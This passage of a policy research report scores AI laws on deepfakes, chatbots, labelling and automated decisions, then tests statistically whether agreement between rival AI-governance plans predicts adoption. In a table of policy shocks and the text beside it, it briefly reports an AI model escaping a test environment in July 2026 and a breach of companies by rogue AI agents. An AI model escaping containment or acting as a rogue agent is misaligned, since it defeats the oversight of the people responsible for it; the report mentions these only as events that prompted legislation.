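The 2 for testing is the easiest score to dispute. Most of the CAC's questions concern content, so a strict coder could say that China has few officials who test for the dangers the plans describe, and give it a 1. A generous coder could point to the Cybersecurity Law, which now commits the state to monitor and assess AI risks, and give it a 3 for December 2026. The incident row also depends on what counts as a serious incident. Providers have had to report illegal content since 2023, and counting that would raise the row to 2 throughout.

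## AI laws that the plans barely mention

The plans did not influence China's binding rules on chatbots and labels, and Western governments have also passed many AI laws that none of the plans proposed. These laws are the comparison group. If governments adopt them about as often as the shared measures, agreement between rival plans has made no visible difference.

### Choosing the comparison group

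A comparison group built from the AI laws that come to mind will consist almost entirely of successes, because a law that passes gets news coverage and a bill that dies in committee rarely does. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, US state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 144 of them. A random sample of 50 of those bills would contain, on average, about six laws and 44 failures.

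Starting from a database such as AGORA would be fairer. A researcher could take from its June 2026 release every text proposed between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2025, whatever its outcome. The researcher would then remove texts that carry one of the twelve coded measures, merge texts that ask for the same thing, and draw a random sample from the rest. The sample needs a fixed number of texts from each jurisdiction because AGORA "skews toward U.S. law and policy", according to an early description quoted in beSpacific's *AI governance documents*.

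The sample also has to be fairly large. If governments had adopted 15 of 50 sampled measures, the estimated adoption rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Even a large sample can't make up for the small number of shared measures. If every AI measure had a 30% chance of adoption, governments would adopt at least two of any four about 35% of the time by luck.

The seven cases below are well-known subjects of AI legislation, picked by hand rather than at random, and they include laws that failed or were scaled back. They help explain why such laws pass, but counts of bills are a better guide to how often they do.

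### How many state laws there are

Trackers define AI laws differently, so their counts of the state AI laws passed in 2025 vary. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 159, while Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, count roughly 100. By Brennen's count, states had passed another 109 by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing AI laws fell from 39 to 29.

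Most of these laws impose no requirements on AI developers. Of the 144 that MultiState counted, 67 restrict deepfakes, 27 contain no mandates and 22 cover only government use of AI. The other 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, including the two frontier laws in California and New York.

About 12% of the 2025 bills became law, but that rate can't be compared directly with the adoption scores, because dozens of bills can contain the same measure. Companion chatbots were the busiest subject of 2026. Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 laws by July, so a chatbot bill was about as likely to pass as any other AI bill. Yet the states score 3 on the measure as soon as one of them passes it. A popular idea has many chances to pass in fifty legislatures, which inflates the state scores for both the shared measures and the comparison group.

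### Intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Social media sites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill. The Senate passed a first version in December 2024, too late for the House to act, and passed the bill again by unanimous consent in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal requirement a year later, as the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) announced.

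The European Union banned AI "nudifier" apps. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the ban as a response to the outrage after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced nude images of people without their consent early that year. Members of the European Parliament proposed the ban in March as an addition to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission had drafted to simplify the AI Act. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

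ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) explains that the ban covers apps built to digitally undress people, as well as general-purpose systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. By the June vote, only eight member states had named the authorities that would police the ban, so enforcement may be weak at first.

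### Chatbots and minors

Five US states passed laws specifically on chatbots in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is typical. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine and have a procedure for users in a mental health crisis. They must also block sexual content for minors and remind minors to take breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

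In 2026 the idea spread to both Republican and Democratic states. Of the 14 laws Brennen counted, eight came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Republicans were more likely to want strict age checks and parental supervision.

Even here, bills often failed. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covers bills that have passed at least one chamber. In late August it listed eight inactive state bills and one that Arizona's governor had vetoed. In Washington and Hawaii, another chatbot bill became law instead. Congress had not passed any bill on the subject, though the House had approved the KIDS Act and two Senate bills had got through committee.

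### Elections, voices and labels

DU-CAID (2026) lists three deepfake laws in Colorado, including a 2024 law that requires disclosure when election messages contain deepfakes of candidates. More than 20 states have laws on election deepfakes, but courts have ruled against some of the strictest. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of one California law on free-speech grounds. In August 2025, the judge struck down another, which required platforms to remove deceptive election content. A U.S. Senate committee approved bills on AI in elections in May 2024, but they expired at the end of that year's session.

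Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, was easier to pass because the state already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. The Act added voice. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that five states have since passed similar laws. New York requires written consent before a company makes a digital copy of a fashion model, and Ohio has banned unauthorised AI copies of people in advertising since March 2026.

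The EU's labelling rules now resemble China's. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI, deepfakes to be labelled, and AI-generated content to carry hidden marks that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators passed in 2024 and amended a year later, requires AI companies to offer a tool for detecting content their own systems produced.

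### Automated decisions

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the first comprehensive AI law in any US state, but the state replaced it with a narrower law before anyone had to comply. The act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and users would have had to take care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

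The retreat took two years:

- **August 2025:** Legislators met in a special session and failed to agree on a rewrite, so they postponed the Act to 30 June 2026. The House voted 48 to 14 for the delay.
- **27 April 2026:** After xAI sued, a federal court blocked enforcement. The state's attorney general had agreed to the pause.
- **1 to 14 May 2026:** A replacement bill went from introduction to signature in two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.
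- **1 January 2027:** The new law's duties begin.

Under Colorado's new law, job applicants rejected with the help of software can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". Employers no longer have to check beforehand whether the software rejects more women than men. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the 2024 Act "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

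Even the weaker version is under pressure. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after the final rules before the first duties take effect (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC complained that the drafts let companies avoid responsibility for the harm their systems cause.

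The EU kept its equivalent duties but postponed them. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* says the delay gives time to finish the technical standards that companies need. Civil liberties groups call it a gift to large technology companies and object that the Commission skipped the usual impact assessment.

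Lawmakers finished this package about a month before the August deadline. They kept the original dates for the core duties on general-purpose models. Those duties fall on far fewer companies than the high-risk rules, which affect employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe.

### Why some of these laws passed quickly

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was signed eleven months after it was first introduced, and the EU's ban began to apply about nine months after the first amendments. Both addressed harms whose victims legislators could meet or read about. TIME (2025) reported that advocates saw the American law as a textbook case of Congress responding to constituents. Chatbot laws followed lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, including 14-year-old Sewell Setzer and 16-year-old Adam Raine. The risks that most concern the halt and deterrence camps have produced no such victims.

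Legislators could also extend laws that people already understood. The TAKE IT DOWN Act treats a fake intimate image like a real one, and the ELVIS Act protects a person's voice as it does their face. But familiarity wasn't enough in Colorado. As Hayden points out, discrimination is already illegal in every state. The 2024 Act would have newly required companies to look for it in advance and document the search, but the replacement removed that requirement.

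That makes cost look more important. Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or posts an image, so they cost large AI developers little. Platforms and technology companies supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Mondaq's *Trump Signs Law Expanding Tech Platform Requirements and FTC Enforcement*. Chatbot laws are harder to explain this way, because they put duties directly on the companies that run the chatbots. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, warned in December that broad definitions and liability in state AI laws could have unintended consequences. States passed chatbot laws anyway, so sympathy for victims can sometimes outweigh industry's objections.

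Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws said that a federal override should exempt child safety. Brennen suggests that this may also have steered legislators towards subjects they thought were safe, such as chatbots, though he expects chatbots would have drawn attention without the order. He describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination.

### What the plans say about these subjects

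None of the seven subjects has a row in the coding table. The halt, race and deterrence plans are about superintelligence, so they don't cover hiring software or companion chatbots. The diffusion plan comes closest to covering these subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor list bias and discrimination among the harms that AI could entrench, but that does not amount to endorsing Colorado's remedy.

The organisations behind the plans have sometimes gone further than the plans themselves. ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path*, campaigned in 2024 for a ban on deepfakes, so the deepfake measures might have one camp's support under the rules for companion documents. The coalition letter that the CAIS Action Fund joined in September 2026 lists children's chatbots as a priority. None of the seven measures is likely to have three camps' support, but this judgement is rougher than those in the coding table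 because it doesn't rest on a line-by-line search of every plan for these subjects.

### Scores

| Measure | Jurisdiction | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 5 Dec 2026 | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms remove intimate deepfakes on request | US federal | 1 | 3 | 3 | Removal duty enforced since May 2026 |
| Law bans AI tools that make nude images of real people | European Union | 0 | 0 | 3 | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
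| Chatbot operators protect minors | US states | 0 | 3 | 3 | California went first with SB 243's duties |
| | US federal | 0 | ? | 1 | House passed the KIDS Act; stalled |
| Election messages disclose deepfakes | US states | 3 | 3 | 3 | Courts blocked stricter California laws |
| | US federal | 1 | 0 | ? | Reversed: committee-approved bills expired |
| Companies need consent to copy a voice or likeness | US states | 3 | 3 | 3 | Tennessee, then others |
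| AI-generated content carries labels | European Union | 3 | 3 | 3 | Applies since August 2026 |
| | US states | 3 | 3 | 3 | California |
| Companies take care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI | Colorado | 3 | 3 | 0 | Reversed; notices and human review replace it from 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk AI meet safety and fairness duties | European Union | 3 | 3 | 3 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

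Colorado's first two scores are the easiest to dispute. A statute scores 3 once it is signed, but a court blocked this one and another statute replaced it before it applied. If statutes counted only once they took effect, all three of Colorado's scores would be 0. The EU's high-risk row would also fall to 0, and its labelling row would reach 3 only in 2026. Illinois could still support a 3 for the states on discrimination, because it bans employers from using AI that discriminates against job applicants, although it doesn't require them to test for discrimination.

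## Whether agreement, security, industry support or cost best predicts adoption

Of the sixteen measures scored for the United States, all four that the rival camps share are now in force at federal or state level, compared with eight of the other twelve. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and industry acceptance could explain it as well as agreement could.

### Rules for the codes

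A statistical test needs one outcome per measure, so the score used here is the higher of the federal score and the best state score. This flatters measures that states can pass, so a federal-only count appears beside the main one. A measure counts as in force if it scores 2 or 3. The columns follow these rules:

- Agreement: the measure is shared, counting companion documents.
- Security fit: the measure would hinder foreign states, terrorists or hackers, or warn officials about them, and a security or export-control agency could run it or use the results.
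- Industry: "opposed" means that the companies affected, or their trade groups, lobbied, sued or campaigned against that kind of rule. Everything else is "unopposed", including cases where companies kept quiet.
- Cost: high if companies must rebuild a product or its security, pay outside examiners or give up sales, or if the government must spend over $100 million a year.

Government testing counts as fitting the security explanation partly because the National Security Agency now has a large role in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that under Executive Order 14409 the agency's director both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. Preemption counts as unopposed because much of the industry asked for it. The coder knew every outcome in advance, which is a reason to distrust the close calls.

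| Measure | Camps for / against | Security fit | Industry | Cost | End 2024 | End 2025 | 5 Dec 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers publish how they manage serious risks | 3 / 0 | No | Unopposed | Low | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Developers protect model weights from theft | 3 / 0 | Yes | Unopposed | High | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Government builds the expertise to test frontier models | 3 / 0 | Yes | Unopposed | Low | 2 | 2 | 2 |
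| The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies | 3 / 0 | No | Unopposed | Low | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent auditors examine frontier models | 2 / 0 | No | Opposed | High | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Developers report serious incidents | 2 / 0 | No | Unopposed | Low | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Government registers AI chips, or sellers track them | 2 / 0 | Yes | Opposed | High | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Developers report large training runs to government | 1 / 0 | Yes | Unopposed | Low | 2 | 0 | 0 |
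| Chip sellers need permission to export | 3 / 1 | Yes | Opposed | High | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Federal law overrides state AI laws | At most 1 for | No | Unopposed | Low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Platforms remove intimate deepfakes on request | Under 3 for | No | Unopposed | Low | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chatbot operators protect minors | Under 3 for | No | Opposed | High | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Election messages disclose deepfakes | Under 3 for | No | Unopposed | Low | 3 | 3 | 3 |
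| Companies need consent to copy a voice or likeness | Under 3 for | No | Unopposed | Low | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-generated content carries labels | Under 3 for | No | Unopposed | High | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Companies take care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI | Under 3 for | No | Opposed | High | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Variants of a measure, such as the separate chip rules, don't get their own rows. Three of the twelve measures in the coding table, all unshared, have no scores: safe harbours for outside researchers, government approval of training runs, and limits on open release of weights. The last six rows are the hand-picked laws, which probably make the unshared measures look better than they should.

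### What a dozen cases can prove

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments adopted five of six measures that the rival plans shared and two of six others. The gap, 83% against 33%, looks strong. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if agreement made no difference to adoption.

Governments adopted seven of the twelve measures. Of the 792 ways to choose seven measures from twelve, 96 include at least five of the six shared ones. Luck alone would therefore produce a gap this large about 12% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they treat a pattern as more than chance.

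The real count is less striking than the invented one.

| | Shared measures | Other measures | Probability by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force at the end of 2024 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 12 | – |
| In force on 5 December 2026 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.27 |
| Not in force at the end of 2024, in force now | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| Reversed at some point | 0 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 0.39 |

The third row, which leaves nine measures, is the fairest test of prediction because two of the four representative plans appeared only in 2025. All three shared measures were adopted, but unshared measures were often adopted over the same period too.

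The reversal rate is even weaker evidence. Preemption was only a proposal when the Senate deleted it. That leaves two rules that governments undid, Biden's reporting duty and Colorado's AI Act. Only one shared measure was in force at the end of 2024, so there was little to reverse.

Only four measures were shared, which limits what their adoption record can show. Even if all four were in force in 2026, the gap between them and the twelve other measures would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if no more than four of the twelve were in force.

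### Changing one code at a time

Each row below makes one change to the 2026 count that a reasonable coder might prefer.

| Change | Shared | Others | Probability by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.27 |
| Diffusion camp's softer view of May 2026 makes export controls shared | 5 of 5 | 7 of 11 | 0.18 |
| The three unscored measures count as not in force | 4 of 4 | 8 of 15 | 0.13 |
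| Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring software keeps the discrimination row at 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 0.39 |
| Only endorsements in the plans' own text count | 2 of 2 | 10 of 14 | 0.55 |
| Illinois's clause on model weights only holds companies to their own plans | 3 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.63 |

The last change depends on how a coder reads one clause of one state law, and it nearly eliminates the gap. The two changes that help agreement most, those for export controls and the unscored measures, together lower the figure to about 0.07. So agreement comes close to the usual threshold only if a coder decides both doubtful questions in its favour.

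Outside the United States, the difference in adoption between shared measures and the others is smaller. In the EU, three of the four shared measures are in force, as are five of the six other measures with EU scores. Publication is the shared measure that the EU hasn't made binding, and the one that California, New York and Illinois all made law.

### The rival predictors

The same test works for the other columns. The federal figures cover the twelve measures with a clear enough federal record, of which only three are in force: government testing, chip export controls and the removal of intimate deepfakes.

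| Predictor | In force, with it | In force, without it | Probability by luck | Federal only, with it | Federal only, without it | Probability by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 4 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.27 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Security fit | 3 of 5 | 9 of 11 | 0.94 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 7 | 0.36 |
| No industry opposition | 9 of 11 | 3 of 5 | 0.37 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 0.76 |
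| Low cost | 7 of 9 | 5 of 7 | 0.61 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 0.64 |
| A shock | 2 of 3 | 10 of 13 | 0.86 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 0.62 |

None of the four factors predicts adoption well. Agreement is the best predictor when state laws are included, but at the federal level 25% of both shared and unshared measures were adopted. Security fit is the best predictor of federal adoption but the worst once state laws are included, which makes sense because states don't handle national defense or intelligence and mostly legislate about consumers, workers and children.

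How well a measure fits security goals also seems to predict the legal route a government takes. Both federal security measures now in force rest on executive authority, while deepfake removal rests on a statute.

The result for industry depends partly on how chatbot rules are classified. The evidence that industry opposed them is thin, mostly a trade group's general complaint about state AI laws. If they were counted as unopposed, ten of twelve unopposed measures would be in force against two of four opposed ones, and the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance would fall from 0.37 to 0.24. Some measures may also look unopposed only because companies' objections went unrecorded. Nothing in the record shows companies campaigning against training-run reports, for example, but they had obvious reasons to dislike them.

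### Where the predictors overlap

Companies opposed none of the four shared measures, so it is very hard to tell whether the measures succeeded because rival camps wanted them or because companies did not object.

| | Shared | Not shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry unopposed | 4 of 4 in force | 5 of 7 in force |
| Industry opposed | No cases | 3 of 5 in force |

Agreed measures still did slightly better in the top row, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 38% of the time. The empty cell matters most because, if agreement had an effect of its own, some agreed measures should have been adopted despite determined opposition, and the table has no example.

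Two measures come close to having both agreement among the rival camps and opposition. Chip export controls have both if the diffusion camp's softer position counts as agreement. They have stayed in force, though the government loosened them in 2025. Audits have support from two camps and failed in two states before Illinois passed them. Both cases suggest that opposition delays or weakens a measure more often than it blocks it, though two cases can't establish that.

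Popular measures can do without the plans altogether, as the laws on intimate deepfakes and chatbots did.

Cost adds almost nothing to industry opposition as a predictor of adoption, because all five measures that companies opposed are also expensive for them. The only expensive measures they did not oppose are labels and the protection of model weights.

### Do shocks force governments to act?

A fifth possible predictor is a shock, meaning a widely reported event that showed the harm a measure targets before officials took the decisive step. Three measures had one: the removal of intimate deepfakes (the victims' stories), chatbot rules (the deaths of teenagers) and chip tracking (the Megaspeed case). The first two are in force and the third is not, an adoption rate no better than that of measures without a shock.

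Hindsight can bias this coding. After a law passes, it is easy to find an event that seems to have caused it, while shocks that led to no law are forgotten. It is fairer to start with the shocks and check which ones led to laws.

| Shock | What followed | Binding on AI developers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Executive Order 14409 in June | No |
| OpenAI model escapes a test environment, July 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced the same month | Not passed |
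| Megaspeed scandal, November 2026 | Rule on overseas data centres within weeks; leaders' deal on chip bills | Binds chip exporters, not developers |

Mythos is a likelier cause of the White House's AI testing framework than the July breach of companies by rogue AI agents. The White House finished the framework weeks after the breach (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but Trump had set the deadline for it in early June. The framework was also a mild response, since companies may decline the tests.

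The classic account of such moments is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the political scientist John Kingdon, which draws on 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon argues that public problems, worked-out proposals and political moods develop separately. Change becomes possible when somebody connects all three during a short "policy window", which a crisis or an election can open. Advocates therefore prepare proposals in advance and wait for a window.

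This suggests a more modest role for agreement. It might not open a policy window, but officials in a hurry may choose a proposal that few people will attack. The response to Mythos fits this idea, since the White House chose testing, which is a shared measure. The table offers no test of it, because none of the three measures with a shock is shared. Kingdon's theory is also hard to prove wrong, since observers tend to identify a window only after a proposal has succeeded. The theory is better at explaining which ideas officials consider than which ones they adopt.

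### What larger studies of American policy found

Political scientists have tried to separate rival influences using far more cases. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002, each the subject of a national survey question. They estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income range. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

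The preferences of average citizens, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them separately. When they put all three into one model, the effect of average citizens almost disappeared. With the other influences held constant, a change had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45% chance if four in five did. Strong interest-group support raised the chance from 16% to 47%. The chance stayed at about 30% however many average citizens were in favour.

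Critics have mostly objected that middle-income and affluent opinion are hard to separate, because the two groups usually want the same things. The measured correlation between their preferences is 0.94, which Gilens and Page reduced to 0.78 after correcting for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which he had set each group's influence. When he gave average citizens a little over half the influence of the affluent, the method estimated their influence at about zero in more than a fifth of trials.

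*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of affluent and middle-income Americans were on the same side in 89.6% of 1,779 cases. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

The most recent critique, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026), goes further and argues that the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whom policy follows. When Enns treated the public as a single group, public support and the position of business groups both predicted adoption, with roughly similar strength. Gilens had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, arguing that average citizens may get the policies they want without influencing them, simply because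 richer people happen to agree.

The rival camps are in the same position, since they got all four shared measures and companies had no strong objection to any of them. If 1,779 cases can't separate two predictors that correlate this closely, sixteen certainly can't. Gilens and Page's model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decides a policy's fate lies outside its three predictors.

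Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues suggest what some of the rest might be in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They sampled 98 issues from the work of Washington lobbyists, interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on about six in ten issues, but where it did, the change was usually large.

Money helped less than most people would expect. Moving from weak to strong resources relative to opponents raised the chance of success over two years from 76% to 94% for groups defending an existing policy, and from 17% to 32% for groups seeking change. One reason is that big spenders on one side usually attract big spenders on the other. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources.

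The president's position mattered more. Defenders of an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was.

That finding fits much of the federal AI record. Trump ended the reporting duty, kept the testing institute, and loosened chip controls. Preemption is the main exception, because he wanted it and Congress refused. This exception is not very surprising, since Baumgartner and colleagues found significant change after four years on only eight of the twelve issues where an administration actively sought it.

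The book's sample came from lobbyists who mostly deal with Congress, so it probably undercounts issues that agencies settle, such as chip controls and government testing. A Cato Institute review notes another limit, which the book concedes: money gets a group into the debate, though it may not decide who wins, and the concerns of poor people rarely reached Congress. A weak link between resources and outcomes is therefore weak evidence about who chose the subjects.

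### The best case for each explanation

The case that agreement predicts adoption rests on timing. Three shared measures were not in force at the end of 2024, and all three became state law within two years. Two of them, publication and whistleblower protection, came in the same California statute, so they are not really independent successes. Research outside AI also supports the case. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied public comments on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015 and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

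That is the closest research comes to showing that agreement between unlike groups has an independent effect. But Dwidar found no such advantage for bipartisan coalitions, and the effect was stronger on subjects that got little public attention, and AI is no longer one of them. Those coalitions also signed comments together, whereas the AI camps mostly reached the same conclusions separately and never lobbied together.

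Fit with security goals best explains what the federal government did without Congress, but it does not explain why there is still no federal requirement to protect model weights, which should be an ideal security measure. Industry acceptance best explains the content of laws, especially what California removed between SB 1047 and SB 53. It does not explain Illinois's audits or the failure of preemption, which much of the industry wanted. A combination seems more plausible than either explanation alone, with federal officials adopting measures that security agencies can use and states adopting measures that companies will tolerate. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and testing it would require new cases.

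Congress may pass the Chip Security Act within weeks as part of the defence act. If it does, chip tracking will rise from 1 to 3. Four of the five measures that industry opposed would then be in force, against nine of the eleven it did not oppose, so industry opposition would no longer predict adoption. At federal level, three of the five security measures would be in force, against one of the seven others. Security fit would then be the strongest federal predictor by some distance, though a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Agreement would be a slightly weaker predictor than it is now, with four of four measures in force against nine of twelve.

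## Whether the plans shaped policy or policy shaped the plans

By December 2026, all four shared measures were in force somewhere in the United States, but this could have happened even if no official had read any of the plans. There are at least four ways the plans and governments could have arrived at the same measures without the plans influencing policy.

### Agreement and adoption without influence

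Authors who want their plan to matter may leave out ideas that no legislature would pass. If authors in several camps do this, their lists will converge on measures that were likely to pass anyway. For example, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, recommended transparency partly because it was "lower-downside and more likely to gain widespread support than other potential regulations". Feasibility explains the halt camp's plans less well, since Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty while conceding that the political will for it did not exist.

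Authors may also endorse what governments are already doing, in which case policy shaped the plans. Endorsing a testing institute that already exists has no downside for an author and makes the rest of the plan look practical.

A third possibility is that readers notice only the plans that contain some respectable proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people publish plans and ten include measures officials are already discussing. If journalists and think tanks write only about those ten, anyone who codes the well-known plans will find agreement and a good adoption rate, even if none of the 50 had any effect. The coded plans include work by a former Google chief executive, the head of Anthropic and a Princeton professor, so this kind of selection is likely. Nobody seems to have coded the obscure plans to check.

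Finally, one event can influence both the plans and policy at the same time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before every coded plan and nearly every government measure in the record. A smaller example is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Between the March 2025 draft and the final text in June, the group added several paragraphs of new evidence on risk, including Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have since asked AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outside verification, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. *AI 2040: Plan A* also proposes a verified slowdown. The lawmakers may have taken the idea from the plan, or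 alarm at the same developments may have prompted both proposals.

### Which came first

The table lists the first official action on each shared measure beside the dates when the camps endorsed it. It includes chip export controls because whether they count as shared depends on one coding decision.

| Measure | First official action | First US law or binding rule | Endorsements, in order | Third camp joins |
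| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers publish how they manage serious risks | Voluntary commitments to the White House, July 2023 | California, September 2025 | *AI as Normal Technology*, April 2025; joint statement, November 2025, for the halt camp; Amodei, 2026 | 2026 |
| Developers protect model weights from theft | Voluntary commitments to the White House, July 2023 | Illinois, 6 July 2026 | *Situational Awareness*, June 2024; *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025; Plan A, 9 July 2026 | July 2026 |
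| Government builds the expertise to test frontier models | British and American institutes, November 2023 | None | IFP list, 2025; joint statement, November 2025, for the halt and diffusion camps | November 2025 |
| The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies | EU AI Act, August 2024 | California, September 2025 | CAIS Action Fund and *AI as Normal Technology*, spring 2025; joint statement, November 2025 | November 2025 |
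| Chip sellers need permission to export | US rule, October 2022 | The same rule | Amodei, October 2024; *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025; MIRI treaty, November 2025 | November 2025 |

In every row of the table, official action came before the first endorsement, and the third camp joined later still. Plan A completed the agreement on model weights three days after Illinois signed its law. Only two of the three camps had endorsed export controls when the Trump administration loosened them in the summer of 2025.

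The clearest case is the joint statement from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published on 12 November 2025, 44 days after Newsom signed SB 53. The statement expressed the hope of encouraging policymakers to pass sensible legislation, but it can't have influenced SB 53, which was already law.

The dates are weaker evidence than they look, though. The 2023 commitments were voluntary, so plans could still have helped to turn them into law. A plan can also appear well after its authors began arguing for a measure. For example, the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, which included a whistleblower clause, about a year before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared.

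If earlier statements count, the plans' agreement and the legislation fall closer together in time. Kokotajlo endorsed both disclosure and whistleblower protection in October 2024. If that counts for the halt camp, and the CAIS Action Fund's work on SB 1047 counts for the deterrence camp, three camps agreed on whistleblower protection by April 2025, when *AI as Normal Technology* came out. SB 53 already contained that protection by then. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analyses a version dated 27 March, which had only whistleblower rules and a plan for a public computing cluster.

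The timing is closest for disclosure. Anthropic published its own proposal for transparency rules on 7 July 2025. If that counts as an endorsement by Amodei, all three camps then supported disclosure. Two days later, Encode AI (2025), a campaign group that co-sponsored SB 53, announced that Wiener was adding disclosure duties to the bill. Two days is too short for anyone to have acted on that agreement. But the article by Ball and Kokotajlo had been public for almost nine months, so it is the best candidate for a joint proposal that reached lawmakers in time.

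### The Ball and Kokotajlo proposal

Ball and Kokotajlo came to the subject as opponents. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Kokotajlo supported SB 1047, partly for its whistleblower protections, while Ball opposed the bill. After the veto they compared notes in private and found that they agreed about much else. Time published the resulting article on 15 October 2024. It contains four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

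- A company tells the public when one of its models first reaches a major new capability, as judged by the company's own safety plan. It need not reveal how it got there, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
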